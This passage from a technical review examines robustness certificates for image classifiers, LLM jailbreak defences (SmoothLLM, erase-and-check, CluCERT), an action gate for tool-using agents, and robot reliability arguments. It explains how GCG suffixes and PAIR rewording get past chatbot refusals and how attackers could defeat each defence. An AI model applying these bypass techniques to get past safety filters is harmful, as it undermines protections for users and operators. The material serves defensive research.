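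Szász and colleagues expect sound verification to require strong assumptions about deployment. If the system always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit.

Another option is to verify the program code, which contains details that standard network file formats leave out. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that software verifiers do not scale well to large networks and that earlier studies found many incorrect results.

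Wrong results also occur in the field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists 437 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool SobolBox. Because the figure combines the two, it is not a count of false certificates. The organisers aim to eventually require a proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists. A small, separate program could then check the proof, so users would not have to trust the whole verifier.

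### Matching the certified and deployed systems

Smoothing has an advantage here because it counts the votes of the network as it actually runs, including its rounding errors. The theorem also allows a network whose answers vary at random, as long as no answer depends on earlier inputs or answers. But the service has to certify with the same system it uses to classify. If it certifies noisy copies in batches of 1,000 and later classifies uploads in batches of 50, a network like those of Szász and colleagues could behave differently in the two cases.

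An operator can check each part of the system separately.

| Part | What can go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and quantization | Converting weights to fewer bits creates a different network | Certify the converted network and compare its file's cryptographic hash with the deployed one |
| Preprocessing | The two systems crop or scale pixel values differently | Send stored uploads through both and compare the exact values that reach the network |
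| Resizing | A small change to the upload becomes a larger one at the network's input | Calculate the most that resizing can stretch a change |
| Hardware arithmetic | Precision, batch size or order of additions differs | Fix the hardware, software versions and batch size, and include a bound on rounding errors |
| Random source | Noise has the wrong distribution, or attackers can predict it | Test the final noise values, and use a cryptographic generator with integer sampling |
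| Certifier code | The program calculates something other than what the theorem requires | Write a second version independently, and attack inputs inside their certified radii |

Resizing can change the radius that applies to an upload, because the attacker changes the upload while the certificate covers the image that reaches the network. If the service shrinks an upload by averaging each block of four pixels, it at least halves the l2 length of any change. A radius of 0.5 at the network then covers changes of up to 1.0 to the upload. If the service also rounds the averages to whole grey levels, the certificate covers changes of only up to 0.5, because changing one pixel by one level can change a rounded average by a full level. Enlarging an image by copying each pixel into a block of four doubles the length of a change, so the same certificate covers changes of only up to 0.25.

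Comparing outputs on stored inputs finds only the differences that those inputs trigger. The backdoors that reduced accuracy to 0.11 percent would be obvious in any test on the deployed hardware, but an attacker could design one that affects only a few images. The comparison also has to be repeated after every driver or software library update, because an update can change the order of additions even when the network's weights stay the same.

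## Language-model filters and agents with certificates

Companies that run chatbots want them to refuse harmful requests. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an answer anyway. One kind adds a string of odd characters, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of the request. An automatic search called GCG uses the model's gradients to find such suffixes. In one test it succeeded on 98 percent of harmful requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2, both open models.

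### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that these suffixes are brittle. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1 percent. They built a defence on this weakness:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and replace a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy with random ones.
2. Run the model on every copy, and have a judge program decide which answers are harmful.
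3. If more than half of the answers are harmful, return one of those. Otherwise, return one of the others.

Their certificate assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable". This means that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix have changed, and works whenever fewer have. Let p be the chance that a copy has at least k changed characters in its suffix, and so gets a safe answer. The chance that the defence returns a safe answer is then

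Σ C(N, t) × pᵗ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. If p = 0.7, at least five of ten copies get a safe answer 95.3 percent of the time. Five are enough because a tie counts as safe. If ties counted as harmful, the figure would be 85.0 percent.

The 95.3 percent applies to one attempt. The service draws new random characters each time, so by the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who submits the same prompt 100 times has about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the service would need about 60 copies per prompt instead of ten.

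More copies help only if p is above one half, and p depends on the attack. The successful prompts against Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a 95-character suffix. If the defence changes 16 characters and k is 8, p is 0.78. If the attacker finds a suffix with a k of 12, p drops to 0.09, and a vote over ten copies almost never stops the attack.

Unlike a norm-ball certificate, SmoothLLM's covers only suffixes with the assumed weakness, and an attacker is free to look for one without it.

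In experiments, the defence cut GCG's success rate to below 1 percent on both models when it used more than six copies. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. PAIR's success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also attacked a stand-in for the defended model and found the resulting suffixes no stronger, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness.

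The random characters also make ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5 percent of the characters changed in each copy, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) makes the same criticism and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning instead.

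Robey and colleagues suggest their own remedy, which is to answer the unaltered prompt unless every altered copy gets a harmful answer. As printed, this rule would undo the defence, because a brittle suffix fails on the copies and the service would then answer the original prompt, on which the suffix works. But they report that the variant was about as robust as the standard method, so the description probably omits a step.

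### Letting the assumption fail

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether suffixes really are k-unstable. They ran GCG and PAIR on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 500 harmful requests. The attacks' success rate fell quickly as more characters changed, but it levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

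success rate after i changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013

They therefore assume only that a copy with at least k changed suffix characters still works with a probability of at most ε (epsilon). This gives

p ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k of the changed characters are in the suffix)

An operator chooses a tolerable ε and finds the matching k on the curve. For ε = 0.05, k is 6. No k gives an ε of 0.01, because the curve never falls below 0.013.

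In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters. At least six changes land in the suffix 97.8 percent of the time, so p is at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies for 95 percent protection, but by their formula two would be enough, and a vote over ten would fail only about once in 50,000 attempts.

That figure is hard to believe, because ε has to hold for each suffix, while the curve averages over many. Suppose one suffix in 20 works however its characters change, and the others always fail after six changes. The average is still 5 percent, but an attacker who finds the suffix that works can use it every time, no matter how many copies are used.

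(The paper calls the original certificate "overly conservative". An assumption that attacks always fail after k changes makes a guarantee too optimistic.)

The estimate also applies only to the attack, model and type of character change that produced it. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and stayed higher once it levelled off, since a persuasive request remains readable with a few typos. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that operators must refit the curve for their own case. If a new attack survived six changes 45 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, the guaranteed protection in their example would drop from over 99.99 percent to 71 percent, and the operator wouldn't know this until someone measured the new attack.

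### Erasing what the attacker added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a method that needs no assumption about brittleness. It uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The method erases the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens, and runs the filter on every version. If the filter flags any version, the method labels the whole prompt harmful.

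The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the erased versions is the original request. If the filter flags the original, the method must flag the attacked prompt too. Like a run-time certificate against inserted words, the method tries the deletions that would reverse the attack.

The method has two broader versions. One erases each block of up to d neighbouring tokens in turn, which covers a block inserted anywhere. The other erases each set of up to d tokens in turn, which covers tokens scattered through the prompt. The number of shortened prompts to check grows quickly with d. With a small filter based on the language model DistilBERT, the second version took 0.3 seconds per prompt for two tokens and 28 seconds for six.

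The certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. It was 92 percent for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100 percent for the DistilBERT filter, which Kumar and colleagues tested on 120 requests. A perfect score on 120 requests is still compatible with a miss rate of 2.5 percent. Without the certified procedure, 12 added tokens were enough to get every harmful request past the DistilBERT filter.

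Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30 percent of the erased versions. This variant has no certificate, but it still caught over 90 percent of attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. A random 30 percent usually leaves out the exact original prompt, so erasing only part of a suffix must often disable the attack. SmoothLLM relies on this brittleness, but the certificate for checking every erased version does not.

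A prompt's meaning can change within the covered set, and the method errs toward labelling prompts "harmful". For example, erasing five consecutive words from "How do I report someone who wants to build a bomb?" leaves "How do I build a bomb?" A good filter flags the shortened question, so the method rejects the original, even though it is reasonable. The simplest version was right at least 97 percent of the time on harmless prompts written by ChatGPT, but those prompts may include few questions of this kind.

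The certificate does not cover rewording, because no erasure restores the original request once the attacker paraphrases it. The attacker can also add d + 1 tokens or start from one of the 8 percent of requests that the Llama 2 filter misses.

### Replacing words

Other certificates cover word replacements. Kumar and colleagues describe earlier ones that allow replacements only from a fixed list of synonyms, which mostly preserves the meaning. But even a near-synonym can change a model's output. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about an airline's "thoughtful" response to delayed flights. Replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" changed whether a language model classified the sentence as positive.

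RanMASK, an earlier method, blanks out random words in many copies of a text and takes a vote. A word the attacker changed can affect a copy only if it isn't blanked out, so a few changed words can shift only a limited share of the votes. CluCERT first shortens the text to its most important words, then makes copies in which random words are replaced with synonyms instead of blanks, which makes the copies easier to understand. It groups the copies by meaning and counts only the votes in the largest group.

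The certified radius is the number of words an attacker may replace. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three collections.

| Task | RanMASK, average radius | CluCERT, average radius |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 1.24 words | 1.58 words |
| News articles, four topics | 2.78 words | 3.51 words |
| School mathematics problems | 0.80 words | 1.16 words |

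The radius does not limit what the new word means. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review is one change, and so is replacing "three" with "four" in a mathematics problem. A certificate with a radius of one word therefore guarantees that the model gives the old answer to the new problem, and that answer is usually wrong. The MNIST classifier with a radius of 0.4 has the same fault.

GPT-3.5 probably doesn't ignore the numbers in mathematics problems, so there is reason to doubt the certificates. The proof requires that a replacement reveal nothing about the original word. A blank meets this requirement, but a synonym doesn't, because a synonym of "good" differs from a synonym of "bad". CluCERT also calculates vote shares among the copies that survive its grouping step, although its theorem covers shares of all copies. Khilji and colleagues found the same mistake in AuditVotes. Finally,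 the bound includes a factor for how often a changed word alters the answer. Wang and colleagues estimate this factor by assuming that the model's answer is independent of whether a copy contains a changed word, but an attacker would choose words for which that assumption is false.

Even a correct proof would apply only to the shortened text. If changing one word leads the model to select different important words, a single edit by the attacker becomes several edits to the shortened text.

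| Certificate | Changes covered | Can the meaning change? |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Suffixes that random changes disable, with no fixed set of texts | Yes |
| Erase-and-check | Up to d added tokens, at the end, in one block or scattered | Yes, an addition can make a request harmless |
| Synonym lists | Words replaced by listed synonyms | Slightly, depending on the list |
| RanMASK | Up to d words replaced by any others | Yes, one word can reverse it |
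| CluCERT | The same, counted on a shortened text, with a doubtful proof | Yes |

### Approving an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to look up a customer's risk score and then approve a payment. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, July 2026) certifies the decision to let such an action go ahead. Its program, called a gate, reads the labels and numbers in the structured record that a tool returns and ignores any free text. A malicious sentence in a web page may cause the model to propose a payment, but it can't change the gate's decision on that payment.

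The record may be slightly wrong, for example because a label names the wrong source or the numbers are out of date. The certificate therefore covers every record with at most one different label and numbers within a distance of 0.10, after scaling to comparable units. The 0.10 is a radius, like those for images, not an error rate.

Suppose a record gives a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check. The company approves payments with scores up to 0.60 from credit checks, but only up to 0.52 from sanctions screening. If the true score is 0.10 higher, at 0.56, the payment is still acceptable. It is also acceptable if only the label is wrong and the 0.46 came from sanctions screening. If both are wrong, the score is 0.56 against a limit of 0.52, and the payment should be rejected. Separate certificates for label errors and numeric errors would both hold for this record, so a system that relied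 on them would wrongly approve the payment.

The gate avoids this by trying every possible label and testing the worst score for each. The test is exact when the company's policy consists of simple limits like these. On records of real card transactions, with a policy the researchers wrote, the gate approved 57 percent of actions and sent the rest to a person.

If nobody has written the policy as rules, a network has to learn it from examples, and the certificate then covers the network's verdict. In one test of such a network, the certificates were true, but 8.2 percent of the certified approvals were unsafe under the real policy because the network had learned it imperfectly.

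A smoothed version of the gate has a further problem: it approves fewer safe actions when its allowed failure probability must cover many decisions. With a failure probability of 0.1 percent for each decision, it approved 12 percent of the actions that were safe throughout the budget. With a total failure probability of 1 percent spread over a million decisions, it approved 0.5 percent.

### The point of failure

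Delattre and colleagues also tested what happens when the errors exceed the budget. They used an ideal gate that knows the real policy and let an adversary choose the worst error of each size. The table shows the share of approvals that became unsafe.

| Error in the record | Finance | Server monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| One label, numbers off by up to 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| One label, numbers off by 0.11 | 4.6% | 8.3% |
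| One label, numbers off by 0.50 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Two labels, numbers off by up to 0.10 | 12.6% | 29.7% |

The zeros follow from the definition of the ideal gate, so they mainly check the program. The other rows are more useful for a security claim, because an operator couldn't tell from the zeros alone whether an error of 0.11 would be harmless or disastrous. The table shows that the budget has no spare margin, and that a second wrong label does more damage than a slightly larger error in the numbers. The operator can compare these figures with the errors in their own system. For an exact gate, the chance of a false approval is at most the chance that a record's error exceeds the budget, so the operator can estimate this limit by measuring how often that happens.

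Publishing the point of failure also helps attackers, but not by much, since the budget already says where the guarantee stops.

The evidence for the budget comes from faults that the researchers introduced deliberately, with 4,000 samples of each type. Faults that affected labels, such as an outdated source, each changed exactly one label. For the faults that the budget is meant to cover, the 95th percentile of numerical error was between 0.079 and 0.095 after the system's ordinary checks had rejected bad records, so up to 5 percent of errors could still exceed the budget. Two other faults, swapped fields and records fetched under the wrong key, usually produced errors far above 0.10, and the operator has to catch those separately.

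The age of the data matters most. For the card transactions, the 95th percentile of the error passed 0.10 once scores were about ten seconds old. At 60 seconds it was 0.17, and 1.8 percent of decisions were false approvals. Delattre and colleagues recommend recalculating scores for each decision. They advise a budget of two labels if an attacker can cause faults. They have not measured how often such faults occur in real systems.

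The certificate covers one decision about one action. It doesn't cover a series of payments that are each acceptable but together too large, or an agent that picks the wrong tool. When attackers steered agents toward a tool for a different kind of action, the rate of unsafe actions was still 31 percent.

### Frontier models

None of these studies documents a certificate for a frontier model of late 2026 or describes a company using a certificate in a product. The text certificates were tested with Llama 2, Vicuna, DistilBERT and GPT-3.5, and SmoothLLM also defended GPT-4 in experiments. The agents in the *CAGE* tests ran on four Qwen models, the largest with 36 billion parameters.

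Some of the guarantees would carry over to a newer model. Erase-and-check depends only on its filter, so an operator could put it in front of any chatbot after measuring the filter's detection rate on current harmful requests. Long prompts would be a problem because covering one inserted block of up to 20 tokens in a 10,000-token document takes about 200,000 runs of the filter, although covering a suffix of that length still takes only 21. An exact gate for an agent's actions would also carry over, since it doesn't depend on the model. However, an operator would have to estimate SmoothLLM's ε again for each new model and each new attack.

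## A robot reliability argument that adds up local robustness

The gate in *CAGE* certifies one action at a time, but a claim about a whole system has to cover everything the system encounters in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, tried to build such a claim from local robustness. They use a robot's safety targets to work out how reliable its image classifier must be, then estimate the classifier's actual reliability by adding up failure rates over small regions of the input space. They tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot.

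The result is a claim about reliability, meaning how often the classifier errs on the inputs it normally receives. Dong and colleagues include security in their argument but do not develop it. A claim about security against an attacker must replace the sum at the end of their calculation with something else.

### From a collision to a classifier requirement

The underwater vehicle inspects equipment such as pipelines and then returns to a docking cage. Its object detector recognises six kinds of object, including pipes, oil barrels and the cage.

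The researchers began with a HAZOP, a hazard analysis method from the chemical industry. Experts take each flow of data in the design and ask what would happen if it were late, missing or wrong. For example, a misclassification can send a wrong value to the path planner, and the vehicle may then hit the equipment it is inspecting. The researchers arranged these chains of events in a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that lead to an accident. Engineers can use the tree to calculate the chance of an accident from the component failure rates, or to divide a tolerable accident rate among the components.

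Suppose the operator accepts one collision in 1,000 missions and allots half of that risk to misclassification. The vehicle passes 20 objects per mission, and a sonar check prevents nine in ten of the collisions that misclassifications would cause. The classifier's error rate p then has to satisfy

20 × p × 0.1 ≤ 0.0005

so p can be at most 1 in 4,000. Dong and colleagues don't give figures like these for their vehicle. They suggest using the safety record of human divers and remote operators as the target, but there is too little data on it.

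### Adding up the cells

The quantity they estimate, λ, is the probability that the classifier gets the next random input wrong. The calculation has four steps.

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label. The cell radius must be less than half the smallest distance between data points of different classes.
2. Estimate Opᵢ, the probability that an input in use falls in cell i. The program places a small bell curve on every collected data point and adds up the curves. The height of the total at the cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's volume, gives Opᵢ.
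3. Estimate λᵢ, the chance that the classifier gets a random input from cell i wrong. The program draws random inputs from the cell and compares the predictions with the cell's true label, which it takes from labelled data in the cell. If the data in a cell have conflicting labels, it sets λᵢ to 1.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

A cell that receives 1 percent of inputs and fails on 5 percent of them adds 0.0005 to the total. Step 3 uses the true label, so a constant classifier gets no credit for its perfect robustness.

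Both factors are estimates, so each has a variance. If all the estimates are independent, the variances of the products add up to V, and the upper bound at 97.5 percent confidence is λ + 1.96√V.

In a toy problem with points in a square and 62,500 cells, the method estimated λ at 0.49 percent. The reported upper bound is also 0.49 percent, but the formula gives 0.88 percent with the reported variance. Either the calculation left out the square root or the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. The ordinary test error was 1.8 percent, nearly four times the estimate. If the data represent real use, as the method assumes, test error estimates the same quantity as λ, so the method probably underestimated it here.

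Images have far too many dimensions for a full grid. Splitting each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit into just two ranges would give about 10²³⁶ cells. The researchers therefore use a network that compresses each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, and they use those numbers to estimate how common each picture is. They then draw a random sample of pictures, measure the failure rate in a cell around each, and average the rates, weighting each by how common its picture is.

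The weighting seems to count frequency twice. If the pictures come from real use, common kinds already appear more often in the random sample, so a plain average would be right. The extra weights give rare pictures too little influence. For an ordinary MNIST network, the plain average was above the test error of 2.35 percent, but the weighted average was only 0.047 percent.

### Results on images and robots

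The last column of the table gives the average size of the smallest change that the DeepFool attack needed to alter the classifier's answer.

| Network | Cell radius | Test error | Estimated λ | Average change needed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 2.35% | 0.047% | 0.198 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 2.12% | 0.018% | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.1 | 8.54% | 31.5% | 0.032 |
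| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1 | 16.28% | 9.7% | 0.337 |

These local results are failure rates under random noise, not certificates. For one MNIST cell, the estimated failure rate was about 6 in 10¹⁹. Plain sampling could not measure a rate that low, so the program works in stages. At each stage, it keeps roughly the tenth of the samples closest to a misclassification, and it multiplies the stage probabilities to get the estimate. A formal verifier could not prove that cell robust, or any of the other three that the researchers tried.

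Dong and colleagues suggest giving partial credit when a verifier proves a region smaller than the cell. In high dimensions, this credit almost disappears. A certificate with radius 0.29 inside an MNIST cell of radius 0.30 covers (0.29/0.30)⁷⁸⁴ of the cell's volume, or about 3 parts in a trillion.

The paper shows the estimates of λ for the robots only in graphs. Adversarial training lowered λ on the underwater vehicle but seems to have raised it on the ground robot, which had to recognise five traffic signs. The ground robot's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, fell from 98.8 to 80.1 percent, and from 99.0 to 52.0 percent for one-way signs. On the underwater vehicle, average precision fell most for the docking cage, from 91.1 to 71.5 percent. The vehicle could therefore have a lower λ and still fail to dock more often.

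The clearest check of the method came from a hospital decision tool with only 11 inputs, where the estimate agreed with the result from 100,000 plain random samples. The robot studies show that engineers can carry out all the steps on a real design, but the studies don't compare the predictions with accidents or failed missions.

### The argument as claims and evidence

Dong and colleagues set out their assurance case as a tree of claims.

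| Claim | Subclaims that support it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is acceptably safe | It meets all its safety requirements, and these are complete and valid | Hazard analysis, and a comparison with human performance |
| It meets its numerical requirements | Each component meets its share | Fault tree |
| Object detection is safe enough | Classification, localisation, timing and tracking are each reliable enough | Developed only for classification |
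| Misclassification is rarer than the required limit, with stated confidence | Each of the four calculation steps is sound | Operational data, density model, local tests and the final sum |

The assumptions appear in the tree as side-claims that the operator has to defend. This is a strength of the template because a reviewer can see where the argument uses a certificate or a robustness test, and what else has to be true for that result to support the claim.

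### The assumptions

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Every cell has a single true label | The nearest differently labelled image may be missing from the dataset |
| The data represent the operational profile | Developers often collect similar numbers of each class, whatever the mix in use |
| The model does better than random guessing in every cell | Some regions may confuse it completely |
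| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Changes in lighting or murky water follow other patterns |
| All the estimates are independent | One density model produces all the estimates of Opᵢ |
| For images, the choice of sampled cells is the main source of uncertainty | Errors in the density model and local tests may matter as much |

The cell radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are just under half the gap between classes. These radii are too large for the first assumption to hold, because people gave some MNIST digits a different label after changes of no more than 0.3. Random noise almost never produces the strokes of another digit, so the problem hardly affects the estimate for random inputs, but an attacker can add those strokes deliberately.

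When a cell has no labelled data, the program gives it the label that the model predicts most often there. If the model predicts the same wrong label throughout the cell, the program records a failure rate of zero.

A change in the operational profile can change the result even if the model stays the same. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. If four in five of a user's questions resemble the first test, we would expect 84 percent correct answers, or 62 percent if the proportions are reversed. Zhao, who also worked on the robot study, adds that a small pixel distance doesn't prove that two inputs pose the same task.

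A profile can also hide dangerous conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides driving conditions by weather and time of day and keeps a separate record for each combination. The detector found 65 percent of pedestrians overall but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few cases, the true rate in those conditions could be anywhere from about 8 to 45 percent. The overall average still helps predict how many pedestrians the detector will miss in a year, but an attacker can wait for fog at dawn or dusk, when the detector misses a larger share of them.

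### When an attacker chooses the cell

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely cells. The classifier fails on 1 in 100,000 inputs in 999 of them and on 1 in 5 in the last. For random use, the sum is

(999 × 0.00001 + 0.2)/1,000 = 0.00021

or about 2 failures in 10,000 inputs. This would meet the requirement of 1 in 4,000 in the collision example. An attacker who can reach the bad cell succeeds 1 time in 5, and five attempts give a 67 percent chance of at least one success.

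For chosen inputs, the sum gives way to a maximum, as the average did for Goodfellow's attackers:

attacker's success rate per attempt = the largest λᵢ among the cells the attacker can reach

Opᵢ is no longer in the formula, because it doesn't matter how rarely ordinary users enter the cell.

Even this maximum applies only if the attacker picks the cell but leaves the exact input to chance. An attacker who controls every pixel needs only one failing input, and a cell with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 contains many. This attacker's success rate is 100 percent if any reachable cell contains a misclassified input that the attacker can find. The ordinary MNIST network had an estimated failure rate of 0.047 percent, yet DeepFool fooled it with an average change of 0.198, which is within the cell radius of 0.3. To rule out such attacks, the operator needs a certificate with the correct label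 for every reachable cell.

If only some of the inputs come from attackers, the overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates with and without attack. With 1 percent of inputs aimed at the bad cell, it is 0.99 × 0.00021 + 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.22 percent, about ten times the rate without attackers. The operator can use this rate to estimate how many failures to expect, but it is of little use if a single failure can sink the vehicle.

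A maximum is also harder to estimate than a sum. An operator who tests 300 randomly drawn cells has a 74 percent chance of missing the bad one. Finding it with 95 percent probability takes about 3,000 random draws. Images have so many cells that random sampling can't establish the maximum.

Software engineers have long known that rare faults matter little to reliability. Zhao recalls a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, so engineers may reasonably leave them alone. But an attacker who knows how to trigger one can cause a failure at any time. Zhao therefore says that reliability claims don't replace security arguments.

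### Safeguards outside the classifier

Where nobody can certify every reachable cell, the rest of the robot has to limit the harm from a wrong answer. In the collision example, suppose an attacker paints one object so that the classifier always gets it wrong. The sonar check would still reduce the chance of a collision with that object to 10 percent, provided that the paint doesn't affect the sonar.

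Limits on the vehicle's actions can protect better, because they can make the classifier's answer irrelevant. If the vehicle stays two metres away from everything its sonar detects, misclassifying a pipe as a barrel can't cause a collision. Docking is an exception, because the vehicle has to approach the cage. Dong and colleagues list acoustic guidance among their mitigations. A vehicle that approached only an object with the right acoustic signal would ignore a pipe painted to look like the cage. The security claim would then depend on the sonar and the signal, which an attacker might block or imitate.

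Redundant sensors help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three sensors each give a wrong answer 1 percent of the time, and the robot fails if at least two are wrong at the same time. If the sensors fail independently, the robot fails about 3 times in 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three, the robot fails about 12 times in 10,000. An attacker who can trigger the shared cause at will defeats the redundancy.

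Some evidence from vehicles suggests that the rest of the system can compensate for classifier errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier tests in which attacks that made a detector miss over 70 percent of objects could still have no effect on the driving, once tracking, planning and control were included. A camera may also detect an object that an attacker has hidden from a laser scanner. But according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or positioning against systems that combine sensors. Most of those attacks targeted something simpler than a complete vehicle, so we can't assume that they would succeed as often against a complete vehicle, or that combining sensors would have stopped them.

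A separate checker can also reject the main system's plan and switch to a fallback, such as stopping. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied what an operator can claim about such a checker from its logs. In their example, the checker makes 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" could mean anywhere from zero to four missed dangers. They found that even deliberately cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The logs are also hard to label, because once the checker has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

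Human review works if the robot can wait safely. A vehicle moving at half a metre per second travels five metres while an operator spends ten seconds on a picture, so it should stop first. The reviewer can also make mistakes, so the fault tree should include the reviewer's error rate, as it does for any other component.

Recovery limits the damage after an error. Before docking, the underwater vehicle could compare the number of assets it has recognised with the number on its inspection list and search again if any are missing. This would catch a pipe that an attacker had disguised, unless the attacker had also planted a fake one to make the numbers match.

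### From component evidence to the whole system

Recent studies have made more progress on combining component evidence than on handling attackers. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the error in what the network measures, such as the robot's position, instead of adding up classification errors. It combines this bound with a model of the robot's motion and its controller to show whether any reachable path over a fixed period leads to an unsafe state. Small errors may cause a collision if they accumulate, but not if the controller corrects them. However, the error bound comes from sample data, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who causes larger errors.

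*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether component failure rates can predict a system's failure rate. Three AI models read pages about chemicals and listed the official hazard statements, and a program took a majority vote of their answers. On pages with several statements, the best model failed in 0 of 70 runs, the second in 7 of 69, and the third in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70.

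The researchers calculated a system failure rate of 3.6 to 6.2 percent from the separate results, assuming independent failures. The range fitted directly to the votes was 1.2 to 5.0 percent. The prediction was roughly right and somewhat cautious, though the test covered only nine substances. The best model alone had a range of 0.05 to 3.6 percent, so adding two weaker models brought no clear benefit.

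Their formula also includes the chance v that the voting program itself fails:

system failure rate = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail)

Adding models can't bring the rate below v. With v at 5 percent, the vote lost nearly all its advantage over the second-best model. An attacker who alters the page before the models read it may also mislead all three at once, and then the vote can't help.

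Xiaofei Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes machine-readable claims that a program combines whenever developers change a component. In a case study, the prototype automatically blocked the release of a system that broke its safety policy. This could keep an assurance case up to date, but the rules for combining claims need proof. One suggested rule gives a pair of voting models the lower of their two robustness scores, so models with 80 and 60 percent accuracy under attack would get 60 percent. Zhao calls this conservative, but if the first model may fail on 20 percent of inputs and the second on a different 40 percent, only 40 percent of inputs are certain to get two correct answers.
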